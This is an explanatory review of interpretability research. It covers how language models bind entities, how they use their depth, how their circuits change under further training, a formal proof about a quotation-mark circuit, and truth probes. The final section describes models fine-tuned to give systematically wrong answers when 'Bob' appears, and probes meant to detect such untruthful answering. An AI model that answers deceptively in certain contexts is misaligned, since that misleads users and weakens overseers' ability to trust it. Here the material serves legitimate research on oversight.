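A text with only two people can also be hard to keep track of. One example is "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares, and Alice consumes drinks." To work out what Bob prepares, a model has to connect "food" with Alice's preparing and Bob's consuming, and "drinks" with Bob's preparing and Alice's consuming.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found that Qwen3-32B stores information about two people at a single token. They gave it descriptions of eight characters and trained probes to read each character's main trait at the ends of sentences. They found one set of directions for the current character and a largely separate set for the previous one. The model used the second set to answer questions such as who came after Alice, but not to name the tall person in a list, even though the probes could read the answer from those directions.

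Many models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2, struggled with sentences like the one about food and drinks, while the newer Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro handled them. Bogdan and Lindsey don't know how the newer models do this. They may make better use of the information about the previous person, which would be extension, or they may have a different binding mechanism.

### Do harder problems use more layers?

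In all these tasks, the model still looks up only one thing. Models might solve problems with several dependent steps by having later layers build on the results of earlier ones. If so, harder problems should use the later layers more.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this on Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They ran each prompt normally, ran it again with one layer skipped, and measured how much this changed what every later layer added to the residual stream:

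effect of layer s on layer l = size of the change in l's contribution / size of l's normal contribution

Csordás and colleagues took the largest effect of skipping each layer across tokens and prompts, so that they wouldn't miss a layer that matters only occasionally. In Llama 3.1 70B, on school maths problems, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had relatively little effect on the layers after it and almost none on the processing of later tokens. Those layers still mattered for predicting the next token. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction and does not compute results for other parts of the network to use.

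To compare easy and hard problems, they reduced the effects to a depth score, where eₗ is the average effect of layer l on later layers at later tokens:

depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

A higher score means later layers matter more. For example, the score is 1.7 for a three-layer network with layer effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and rises to 2.3 if the effects are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5.

The depth score did not rise with difficulty on MATH, a collection of maths problems with official difficulty levels, or on MQuAKE, a set of questions that chain facts together, where difficulty was measured by the number of hops. Both tests used 20 examples at each level.

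Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, reached the same conclusion with everyday language questions, school maths and competition maths. They looked for the layer at which a model switches from mostly erasing information in the residual stream to strengthening it. In the 64-layer Qwen2.5-32B, this was layer 43 on the language questions and layer 46 on both kinds of maths.

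Their other measures were less reliable. One of them put the transition in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at layer 20 on the language questions, layer 1 on school maths and layer 24 on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable.

### Evidence that depth use does change

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to this conclusion in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They point out that the earlier studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty only loosely. They instead used stories about families, with chains of 2 to 10 relationships and one-token answers. For example, if Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister named Elizabeth, then Elizabeth is Michael's daughter.

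In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the correct answer began to appear several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. The evidence is suggestive but limited, because the larger models often got the long chains wrong. In Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct answer appeared in the middle layers for up to half of the 10-hop stories but in the final output for only about 10%, possibly because the prompts didn't use the format the model was trained on.

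Curth and colleagues also changed one relationship in a story, then restored its original internal value at different layers and tokens. This showed at which layer information about the relationship moves to other tokens. In most of the models, it moved at an earlier layer when the chain was longer. The depth score of Csordás and colleagues could miss a model that makes room for extra steps by starting earlier, because the score rises only when the balance shifts towards later layers.

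Training on the stories made the pattern clearer. When the researchers updated all the parameters of GPT-2 and Pythia models, correct answers to harder stories appeared later in the network, especially in the larger models. But these models got worse on chains longer than any in training and lost their general language ability. Models given small updates only to their attention blocks kept that ability and handled the longer chains, yet solved easy and hard stories at similar depths. So a method that uses more layers for harder problems will not necessarily extend to still harder ones. The longest stories may have contained shortcuts, because the family trees had only three generations.

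Csordás and colleagues had similarly found that small networks trained from scratch on arithmetic used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a design that reuses its layers, as looped transformers do. A pretrained Llama model changed only marginally when they trained it further on the same kind of problem. This suggests that standard transformers can learn to adjust how many layers they use, but that ordinary pretraining does little to encourage this.

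### Answers that appear before their intermediate steps

A model may use more layers on a longer chain without working through it in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE questions that the models answered correctly. To see what an internal value contained, the researchers inserted it into a separate prompt and read the text the model then wrote.

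On two-hop questions, the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as in the small transformers where John Lennon appears before Yoko Ono. The order could reverse on four-hop questions. In Llama 3, the final answer became readable at layer 4.2 on average, at the last token of the question, but the first bridge entity only at layer 5.6, at the name of the entity the question starts from.

Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many facts related to the question and later attention layers select among them. If so, the model might recall a likely answer from the wording of the last few hops before identifying all the intermediate entities. Looped transformers learned a similar shortcut when different chains of facts kept merging. An entity can also be present in a form that the method can't read, so the model may not compute entities in the order they become readable. Still,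 the result suggests that a circuit found on two-hop questions may not describe how the same model answers four-hop ones.

### A steady depth score can hide a change of mechanism

The work on lists found that the balance between existing mechanisms shifts as items are added, while the work on depth mostly found no extra sequential computation as steps are added. These results are compatible because they concern different kinds of difficulty and different levels of detail.

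In Gemma-2-2b, for example, the positional and lexical mechanisms both use information stored in layers 12–19, so a model could switch almost entirely from one to the other without changing its depth score. Csordás and colleagues write that models process everything with "a fixed circuit", but their measurements support only the weaker claim that the distribution of work across layers stays about the same, which doesn't establish that models reuse the same circuit. The list experiments cannot show what happens when one lookup depends on another, because every question needed only one lookup.

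### Models that reason in text

Neither study followed a model through its own written reasoning on increasingly hard problems. Csordás and colleagues suggest that writing out steps makes up for the missing sequential computation. Hu and colleagues compared ordinary Qwen2.5 models with versions trained to write long chains of reasoning and found no increase in effective depth. They attribute the trained versions' better reasoning to the longer text. This finding would fit a model that reuses the same computation for many small steps, but similar depth does not show that the computation is the same.

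An average over a whole answer may also hide differences between tokens. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how late in the network each prediction settles when reasoning models answer competition maths and science questions. Predictions of words such as "and" often settled early, while predictions of results after a plus or equals sign settled late. Answers with a larger share of late-settling tokens tended to be more accurate in 30 of 32 combinations of model and test. Longer answers tended to be less accurate.

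Chen and colleagues grouped answers to different questions together, so this result does not show that harder questions use more layers. The questions that models usually get wrong may be the ones with fewer late-settling tokens. More room to reason also doesn't guarantee that a model works step by step. Liang and Pan found that in the model that reasons in latent steps instead of text, the final input largely reached the answer by a route that bypassed those steps.

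Written reasoning could make position more or less reliable for retrieval. Once a model has copied the relevant pair out of a list of twenty, it has only a short passage to search, which might make position reliable again. But a long chain of reasoning adds names, numbers and intermediate results that the model has to distinguish. Repeating the patching experiment at each lookup in a written solution could show which effect is larger.

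## What further training changes: pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers often keep training a model after researchers have analysed it. They may continue pretraining on more text, fine-tune the model on a narrower set of examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. Any of these can make the model better at hard problems, but could also change a mechanism that someone has already verified. Some researchers compare a model's components before and after such training, while others compare only its outputs and infer the procedure from them, a common approach in the debate about reinforcement learning.

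### New heads for the same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits through the pretraining of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 saved snapshots each, taken over 300 billion tokens of training. They searched five of the models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, for circuits behind four simple tasks: completing a sentence with the right name, choosing "he" or "she" for a named person, giving a possible end year for a war, and matching a verb to its subject. A circuit had to achieve at least 80% of the full model's performance.

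Models of different sizes learned each task after training on similar amounts of text, usually when the attention heads needed for that task appeared or shortly afterwards. But individual heads did not keep their roles. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Towards the end of training, the main head for continuing sequences such as 11, 12 stopped doing so just as a head in the last layer became better at it, and the model's performance hardly changed.

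To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues returned to the name-completion circuit. For each of its steps, from detecting the repeated name to producing the answer, they measured how much of the work the expected heads did:

share of the work = effect of ablating the expected heads / effect of ablating everything that could affect the same step

In the four models they tested, these shares stayed stable once the circuit had formed. They were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that produce the answer. The models kept using the same algorithm while the components that carried it out changed. A developer who monitored a particular copying head would have lost the signal at 30 billion tokens, even though the model was still completing names in the same way.

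A share of 50% leaves room for other components to contribute a lot, perhaps in different ways at different times. The researchers also tested the algorithm on only one of the four tasks, and the sentences never got harder. They expect there might be less stability on complex tasks, which a model could solve in more ways.

### Fine-tuning that strengthens a circuit

Fine-tuning can improve a skill that its examples don't directly teach. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies a case where training on arithmetic made a model better at tracking objects in boxes. A prompt lists the contents of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F", and ends with "Box F contains the".

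They found a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B and then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, with all the other heads ablated:

| Model | Further training | Accuracy of the full model | Accuracy of Llama-7B's 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with a small set of added parameters | 82% | 73% |
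| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, updating all parameters | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored about zero. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the original 72-head circuit alone did better than the whole original model, but scored 9 or 10 points below the full fine-tuned model. A new search in those models found circuits of 175 heads that included almost all of the original 72. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones, so fine-tuning extended the circuit without adding a new step to the algorithm.

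In all four models, the circuit finds the answer by its position. When Prakash and colleagues copied position information from a prompt about the third box into a prompt about the first, the model tended to name the object in the third box. They also ran the same prompt through Llama-7B and the fine-tuned model, then copied the output of the heads that fetch the answer from the second model into the first. This raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy, so the two models must represent this information in compatible ways. But those heads come last in the circuit, so their output reflects improvements in any earlier step, and the test doesn't show where the improvement begins.

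The experiment left all the MLP blocks in place, so any change in them would count as part of the old circuit. It also used only seven boxes. In other models, position accounts for much less of the behaviour in the middle of a list of twenty, so a stronger positional circuit might not help much there.

Prakash and colleagues studied one harmless task and three fine-tuned models. This is weak evidence for their suggestion that a carefully trained base model would greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour.

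### When a model stops writing from left to right

A more drastic kind of training changes how the model produces text. Developers can further train an ordinary language model to become a masked diffusion model, which starts with gaps and fills them in over several passes, using the words on both sides. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) compares two such models with their originals: Dream with Qwen2.5-7B, and DiffuLLaMA with LLaMA-2-7B.

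For each model and task, they selected the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. They measured how many of these the two models shared, using the Jaccard index, and how deep in the network they lay, as an average layer weighted by importance:

| Task | Overlap, Qwen and Dream | Average layer | Overlap, LLaMA and DiffuLLaMA | Average layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a name | 0.193 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 0.088 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
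| Giving a war's end year | 0.290 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 0.054 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 0.008 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 0.032 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Filling in a missing phrase | 0.225 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 0.018 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

An overlap of 0.193 means Qwen and Dream share about 320 of their top 1,000 connections for completing names. They share about 16 for Countdown, the puzzle of combining numbers to reach a target.

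Kong and colleagues conclude that the conversion preserves more of the old mechanism when the earlier text is enough to find the answer, and reorganizes it when the answer depends on the whole sequence. The change in depth supports this in both pairs of models. The overlap in connections does not distinguish the two kinds of task, since Qwen and Dream share more connections for missing phrases than for names.

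Ablations suggest that the shared connections matter. Removing those used for name completion reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while removing an equal number of unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On Countdown, ablating the early parts of the converted models did much more damage than ablating random or later parts.

Dream solved 47.7% of the Countdown puzzles and Qwen 23.6%, so this is also the task on which the model improved most. But Kong and colleagues searched for circuits using only problems that both models solved, so the computation had moved even on puzzles that Qwen could already do. A verified account of how Qwen solves those puzzles would probably not describe how Dream solves them.

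This looks more like replacement than any result in the Pythia or Llama-7B studies does. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Kong and colleagues did not test whether Qwen's circuit still works inside Dream, and a low Jaccard index alone is weak evidence of a different mechanism. The conversion also changed the training data, the objective and the way the model generates text at the same time, so we can't tell which change moved the computation.

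### Choosing between known strategies

In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a model usually gets a reward for a correct final answer, whatever method it used, so it could discover a method that nobody showed it. *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) looked for new methods in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and found none.

The task was arithmetic modulo 11, with arbitrary symbols in place of the numbers so that the model could not simply rely on arithmetic it already knew. Some problems give a starting number and ask for the result of several operations, while others give the result and ask for the starting number. A forward strategy applies the operations in order, and a backward strategy undoes them from last to first. Either can solve both kinds of problem, but the wrong choice leads to awkward algebra.

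The researchers first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate worked solutions. These solutions covered problems with two to five steps and used the forward strategy, the backward strategy, or a random mixture of the two. Reinforcement learning came next. The table shows accuracy on problems with six to nine steps:

| Strategy in the worked solutions | Before reinforcement learning | After practice on 2–5 steps | After practice on 6–9 steps |
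|---|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

The model that knew both strategies learned which one suited each problem within about 40 training steps, then slowly got better at carrying them out. A model that knew only one strategy could improve at it but never found the other. When a model knew only the backward strategy, its accuracy rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that ask for the starting number, but stayed at about 12% on the other kind.

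Further training on short problems made both single-strategy models slightly worse on long ones. A developer who continued training a model only on easily checked cases could therefore weaken its skill on harder ones without noticing.

If each strategy has its own mechanism inside the model, then learning to choose between the strategies changes the mixture of mechanisms the model uses, and getting better at one strategy reuses a mechanism it already has. But Krishnamurthy and colleagues identified the strategies from the written solutions, so the experiment doesn't establish how the model implements either one.

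### Building shortcuts from known steps

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, reached a more positive answer by training a small transformer from scratch, so they knew everything in its training data. The data consisted of strings of symbols and rules for rewriting them. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". They trained the model on long chains of single rewrites, some of which made the string longer and some shorter.

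Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for reducing a long string to the right single symbol. The model had only 256 tokens for its solution, too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of 80 test problems at least once in 1,024 attempts, and none of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems in those groups within 16 attempts.

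It did so by combining rules, for example going straight from "bae" to "a" without writing "bc" in between. At first, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened the single rewrites. Combined rewrites began to increase after about 5,000 training iterations, and by about iteration 12,500 they outnumbered the single ones. Later, the model also learned to apply two independent rules at once. By the end, most of the combined rewrites it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints.

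Invalid shortcuts could also have earned the reward, which depended only on the format of the steps and the final symbol. To see why the model mostly avoided them, Abdulsalam and colleagues analysed the training method, called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares the attempts. In a simplified version of the method, the pressure towards any feature of a solution is proportional to:

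share of successful attempts with the feature − share of failed attempts with the feature

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed. If a valid shortcut appears in 3 of the 4 successes and 3 of the 12 failures, the difference between the two rates is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and training encourages the shortcut. If an invalid shortcut appears in 2 of the successes and 9 of the failures, the difference is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, and training discourages it. A simpler method, rejection fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate its own successful attempts and ignores the failures, so the model copies both shortcuts. In the experiment, that method improved faster at first, then levelled off and produced many more invalid rewrites.

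The researchers found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logical circuits. They first taught it to remove one gate at a time. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 attempts on four sets of 40 that were too long for that method, while the starting model rarely solved any in 1,024. Every success used at least one valid combined step. In 7 of the 9 circuits where the researchers tested it, the model could also apply a simplification that it had never seen demonstrated and that training had never required, so it had evidently learned something more general than a list of rewarded strings.

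### What counts as new

The two studies define a new strategy differently. Krishnamurthy and colleagues treat a strategy as an overall plan, such as working backwards, and count better combining of known steps as improvement of an existing strategy. Abdulsalam and colleagues count a reliable combined step as a new strategy, even though its components are old. Going directly from "bae" to "a" would probably not count as new under Krishnamurthy and colleagues' stricter definition.

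Failing 1,024 times shows that the pretrained model was very unlikely to find a solution, but it doesn't prove that a solution was impossible. The model knew all the rules for the hardest strings, but the space limit left no room to apply them one at a time. The result shows that the model learned to compress a known procedure rather than discovering how to solve a problem whose steps it did not know.

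The findings are closer than they first appear when we compare what the models had seen before reinforcement learning. Krishnamurthy and colleagues also tested problems with several linked parts, each using the answer to the one before. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to problems with three to five parts if the worked solutions included two-part problems, but brought no improvement if they included only separate problems.

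Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often one shortening step followed another in pretraining. When such steps rarely came in a row, the model never reliably learned to combine them. Adding more shortening steps without putting more of them in a row did not fix this. In both studies, reinforcement learning built longer or more compact combinations only when earlier training had included some steps in a row.

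A third result is hard to interpret without control over the earlier training data. In an experiment by Yuan and others, a model learned through reinforcement learning to combine functions that it had learned separately. Krishnamurthy and colleagues acknowledge a tension between this experiment and their own work. Abdulsalam and colleagues point out that the experiment started from a large pretrained model, which may have picked up the habit of combining functions during pretraining. That is hard to rule out for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

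### Separate skills or combined ones first?

A developer might hope to train and verify each skill separately, then use reinforcement learning to combine them. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this plan on questions about fictional people. For example, to name the occupation of a chief newspaper editor's business partner, a model might have to read the editor's name in the prompt, then recall from training who the partner is and what they do.

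After supervised training on questions that mixed reading and recall, Qwen-2.5-1.5B reached 90% accuracy on familiar sequences of relations, 76% on new sequences of familiar relations, and 18% when a relation had not appeared in any training question. A model that had practised reading and recall separately scored 35%, 28% and 24% on the same three tests, but reinforcement learning on 12,800 mixed questions then nearly doubled its performance. Models that started at a similar level after limited practice on mixed questions gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning, and models that had learned only reading or only recall did not generalize well either.

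Cheng and colleagues also found that, before reinforcement learning, 86% of the persistent errors of the model with separate skills occurred when it had to use the prompt, usually early in the solution. Afterwards, 70% occurred when it had to recall a fact, usually near the end. Tests designed around the original model's weak point would therefore have missed most of the persistent errors that remained after reinforcement learning.

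*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that reinforcement learning on chains of string operations prepared a model for longer chains better than reinforcement learning on single operations. After supervised training on chains of three operations, the model's accuracy on new chains of four was 4.8%. Reinforcement learning on single operations raised this to 14.8%, while reinforcement learning on three-step chains raised it to 42.6%. When the researchers left some operations out of reinforcement learning, adding chains that contained them restored performance on longer chains, but adding the operations individually did not.

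The studies disagree partly because the researchers varied different stages of training. Cheng and colleagues varied the supervised stage and always used mixed questions for the reinforcement learning that followed, so their results don't conflict with the finding that reinforcement learning needs combined tasks. Kong, Liu and colleagues did get a different result for the supervised stage, where chains worked better than single operations. They tested new combinations of known operations, whereas in Cheng and colleagues' study separate training had its clearest advantage on relations missing from the training questions.

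He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found a similar asymmetry with data structures such as lists and search trees. Training on single operations, such as inserting one item, transferred poorly to sequences of operations, but training on sequences largely preserved or improved performance on single operations. The gap was widest when a model had to work through separate branches and then merge the results. On these tasks, a model trained only on single steps was close to perfect on each step, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

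He and colleagues give two reasons: an early mistake spoils everything that depends on it, and a long task produces intermediate states that rarely occur in single-step practice. In a long task, a verified skill may therefore be applied to inputs on which nobody has tested it.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) suggests that two measurements of the starting model could explain much of the disagreement about reinforcement learning: whether it ever produces a complete solution in a realistic number of attempts, and whether it can carry out each step separately. This gives three main cases:

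- If the model can do both, reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable.
- If it knows the steps but almost never produces a complete solution, it may learn to combine them, provided that some attempts succeed and earn a reward.
- If it lacks some of the steps, it probably needs other training first.

In experiments with three small language models, some models that could carry out every step reliably did not improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples combining the steps was enough to get reinforcement learning started. Qu's account is consistent with the need for two-part examples reported in *Select and Improve*, but it predicts only whether a model will improve, not what will change inside it.

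### Which problems a model masters first

Reinforcement learning improves a model on some problems sooner than on others of the same size. The planning difficulty that Park and colleagues found in Countdown also affected the order in which models learned to solve the puzzles. Models first mastered solutions that split the numbers into two equal groups, such as (A + B) × (C − D), and usually had the most trouble with those that leave a complicated expression for the end, such as A / (B − C/D). The same order appeared in five-number puzzles, which the models had not been trained on.

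The gap was smaller in larger models but did not disappear. When the main operation was division, the 7-billion-parameter model was right 91% of the time with balanced solutions and 80% of the time when the complicated part came last. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning learned the structures in a different order, so how hard a structure is to learn depends on the training method as well as the puzzle.

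Park and colleagues also removed one pattern, A/B + C, and all its four-number extensions from the training puzzles. The model still learned to use them, starting with the three-number version. Before training, it could already write such expressions but almost never wrote them for the right puzzle, even with 512 times as many attempts. So it may have learned mainly when to use a form it already knew, much like the models that learned to choose between forward and backward strategies.

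There are signs of the same preference outside puzzles. Goedel-Prover-V2-32B is a model that writes computer-checked mathematical proofs. In a set of examples it learned from, 35% of the proofs with two subtasks left most of the work for the second. After reinforcement learning, the share was 29% in the model's own proofs on the same problems. The researchers had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so some of this change may have happened earlier.

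An average score can hide these differences. If a developer tests a model on four-number puzzles after its overall accuracy has risen, most of the successes may come from balanced solutions, and the developer would learn little about the structures the model has yet to master.

### What the outputs leave open

Comparisons of model internals suggest that a mechanism is more likely to survive further training when the new training requires the same kind of computation. With more pretraining on similar text, models kept the same algorithm for completing names, although its components changed. Fine-tuning on arithmetic extended the circuit for tracking objects. Similarly, small addition models reused most of their components when researchers retrained them on subtraction. Mechanisms came closest to being replaced when training changed how a model generates text, on tasks where the new method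 lets it use the whole sequence. This pattern is only a reasonable guess, because the comparisons cover so few models and tasks. Ungrokking is an exception, since small networks lost a general method when they continued training on too little of the same data.

For reinforcement learning, the outputs are compatible with more than one internal change. A model that writes out "bc" between "bae" and "a" can use the same layers twice, once for each rewrite. If it skips "bc", it may perform both rewrites inside the network, which could require a second copy of a rule in later layers. This would be extension. It may instead have learned the combined rewrite as a separate rule, which would be replacement. Both produce the same text, and in both cases a reader would see fewer of the steps than before.

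The method that Prakash and colleagues used on fine-tuned models could help distinguish these possibilities. Researchers could find the components that Qwen3-4B uses to remove one gate, ablate them after reinforcement learning, and check whether the combined steps fail too. They could also copy values from the trained model into the original to see which ones let the original take the shortcut. Cheng and colleagues similarly propose to study how reinforcement learning recruits the attention heads for reading and recall in their own models.

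## Do proofs and truth probes made on easy cases hold on hard ones?

A property that researchers verified earlier may no longer hold after further training or on a harder problem, even if the model still uses the same mechanism. How far the property extends depends partly on whether they tested it on sample inputs, confirmed by intervention that a particular mechanism produces it, or proved it for every input in a stated set.

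### Samples, interventions and proofs

If a circuit gets all 256 randomly chosen prompts in a test right, its true error rate on prompts of that kind could still be as high as 1.2% (at 95% confidence). The test doesn't cover other kinds of prompt, and the result is even weaker evidence if the researcher used the same prompts to choose the circuit.

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, searched a model the size of GPT-2 small for a circuit that closes a square or curly bracket with the matching symbol. The first circuit was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but wrong on 9 of 256 new ones. Selecting on 512 prompts left one error in 256. Selecting on 768 gave a circuit with no errors on 512 new prompts, but it contained all 144 of the model's attention heads.

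Even when an intervention confirms a mechanism, the model may have backups for it. Somani ablated two attention heads that the search had selected for closing quotation marks, and the model still chose correctly on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts.

A proof covers every input in its set, including any that nobody would think to sample. The known-good standard for adders falls between sampling and proof.

### A proof about quotation marks

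Somani did prove a result for closing quotation marks, where the model has to choose between a single and a double mark. Ordinary attention multiplies changing quantities together, which made the original circuits too complicated for an automatic solver. Somani therefore rebuilt the mechanism in three steps:

1. Train a GPT-2-sized model with simpler nonlinear functions, then remove the parts that rescale the residual stream.
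2. Replace the attention patterns of the selected heads with short programs that decide where to read from, based on the tokens and their positions.
3. Freeze all the other parameters and adjust only what these heads copy and write.

The finished circuit has three connections. The embeddings feed the first MLP block, the block feeds one program-controlled head, and the head sets the logits of the two marks. In 67 seconds of exact arithmetic, Somani's verifier confirmed four properties over 1,280 prompts:

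- The circuit chooses the same mark as a simple reference program on all 1,280.
- Changing irrelevant content in a prompt does not change the choice.
- Each connection is necessary, since removing it changes the answer on 640 prompts.
- Changing every number in the final residual stream by up to 0.01, in any combination, cannot change the choice.

The last property follows from a formula for the largest safe change:

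largest safe change = lead of the right mark / Σ |uᵢ − vᵢ|

The lead is the gap between the two marks' logits, and u and v are the weights that turn the residual stream into those logits. In the worst case, every number shifts in the direction that shrinks the lead. With a lead of 0.3 and a sum of 20, the choice is safe against any change smaller than 0.015. The smallest value across the 1,280 prompts was 0.01515, so they all pass at 0.01. This guarantee covers small disturbances at the end of the circuit, but not rewording or lengthening a prompt, which can change the residual stream by much more.

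A prompt outside the 1,280 needs its own calculation, and the circuit may fail on it. Somani reports one such failure on a very short input. Changing any weight in the circuit means repeating the check for every prompt, because the arithmetic uses exact values. Changing weights elsewhere would leave the proof about the isolated circuit intact, but the rest of the model might then override the circuit. Somani recorded digital fingerprints of the frozen weights, which let others check whether they have the same model.

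Repeating the check is quick if the circuit survives. Finding a circuit for a new task can be much harder, even when the task looks almost identical to the old one. Brackets and quotation marks both require the model to find the opening symbol and match it, but the search found a nearly perfect circuit of 17 connections for quotation marks and needed 340 for brackets. Somani has not yet verified a bracket circuit in a model of this size.

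The proof also covers only the circuit, and a model can contain a sound mechanism without depending on it. In an earlier attempt, Somani trained the whole model after installing the programs. The model got every prompt right, but removing the programs changed none of its choices.

### Alice, Bob and questions that get harder

No one can write a reference program that decides whether any given long technical argument is true, so researchers are trying truth probes instead. A linear probe multiplies each of a model's internal values by a learned weight and adds up the results, so that a high total means "true". The weights define a "truth direction". Researchers train the probe on statements they can check and hope it also works on statements they can't.

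Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, designed an early test of this hope, using models with at most 12 billion parameters:

1. They collected 12 sets of questions, each with a measure of difficulty and a rule that produces plausible mistakes. For addition, difficulty is the size of the smaller number, and the rule accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high. For 37 + 48, it accepts 95 instead of 85.
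2. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when "Alice" appears in the prompt and to follow the mistaken rule when "Bob" appears.
3. They trained probes on Alice's easy questions, meaning the easiest 25%.
4. They tested the probes on Bob's hard questions, the hardest 25%.

In Alice's contexts, the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, so a probe could learn to track either one. The two can differ on Bob's questions, so testing the probe there can show which one it tracks.

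To score the probes, Mallen and colleagues used AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, while a score near 0 means the probe has true and false reversed. They then calculated how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each probe recovered:

gap recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

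The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's contexts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts. On hard questions, the floor averaged 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering 75% of the gap. It recovered 89% when the researchers trained it on Alice's questions of every difficulty and tested it on Bob's. The difference of 14 percentage points is only a rough estimate of the loss from training on easy cases, because the two tests also used different questions.

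Results on individual tasks varied widely around the average. The best method recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. Probes in the middle layers usually tracked the truth, while some in later layers followed Bob's wrong answers. A good score on Alice's questions was not a reliable way to distinguish the two.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect when a model was answering in an unusual way, without judging whether the answer was true. They recorded probe scores from every layer on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores on a new question departed from that pattern. The best version separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of 0.95. Someone would still have to decide how large a departure should raise an alarm, and truthful answers to hard questions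 may also look unusual compared with answers to easy ones.

### More steps and longer conversations

Many of Mallen and colleagues' hard questions involved larger numbers or less populous cities, but no extra steps. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, made statements harder by adding steps. They trained probes at every layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table shows the pattern in Llama-3.1-8B:

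| Statement | What the model must do | Where truth became readable |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | Recall a fact | Early to middle layers |
| Paris is not in Australia. | Recall a fact and apply "not" | Early to middle layers |
| Exactly two of these five cities are in Germany. | Recall five facts and count | Later layers |
| (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13 | Calculate in three steps | Later layers |

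A probe trained on simple facts classified new ones almost perfectly from layer 4 onward. But in layers 4–10, it labeled almost all true statements with "not" as false and almost all false ones as true. This problem disappeared in the middle layers. Tests on simple facts alone would have made the early and middle layers look equally good.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when a model recalls facts, and become unreliable when it must compute and store intermediate results. Consistent with this, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on single facts also worked when "and" or "or" joined two facts, though less well with "or".

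However, Poulis and colleagues scored the probes against the correct answer, whether or not the model had worked it out. If a small model can't finish a three-step calculation by the end of the statement, there is no true-or-false judgment for the probe to detect, so the probe could fail even if the model represents truth in the same way on easy and hard statements.

Changing the format seems to matter less than adding steps. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested whether probes trained on plain statements also work on similar statements in chat format. The probes scored 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. But the researchers warn that such probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is, rather than what the model believes.

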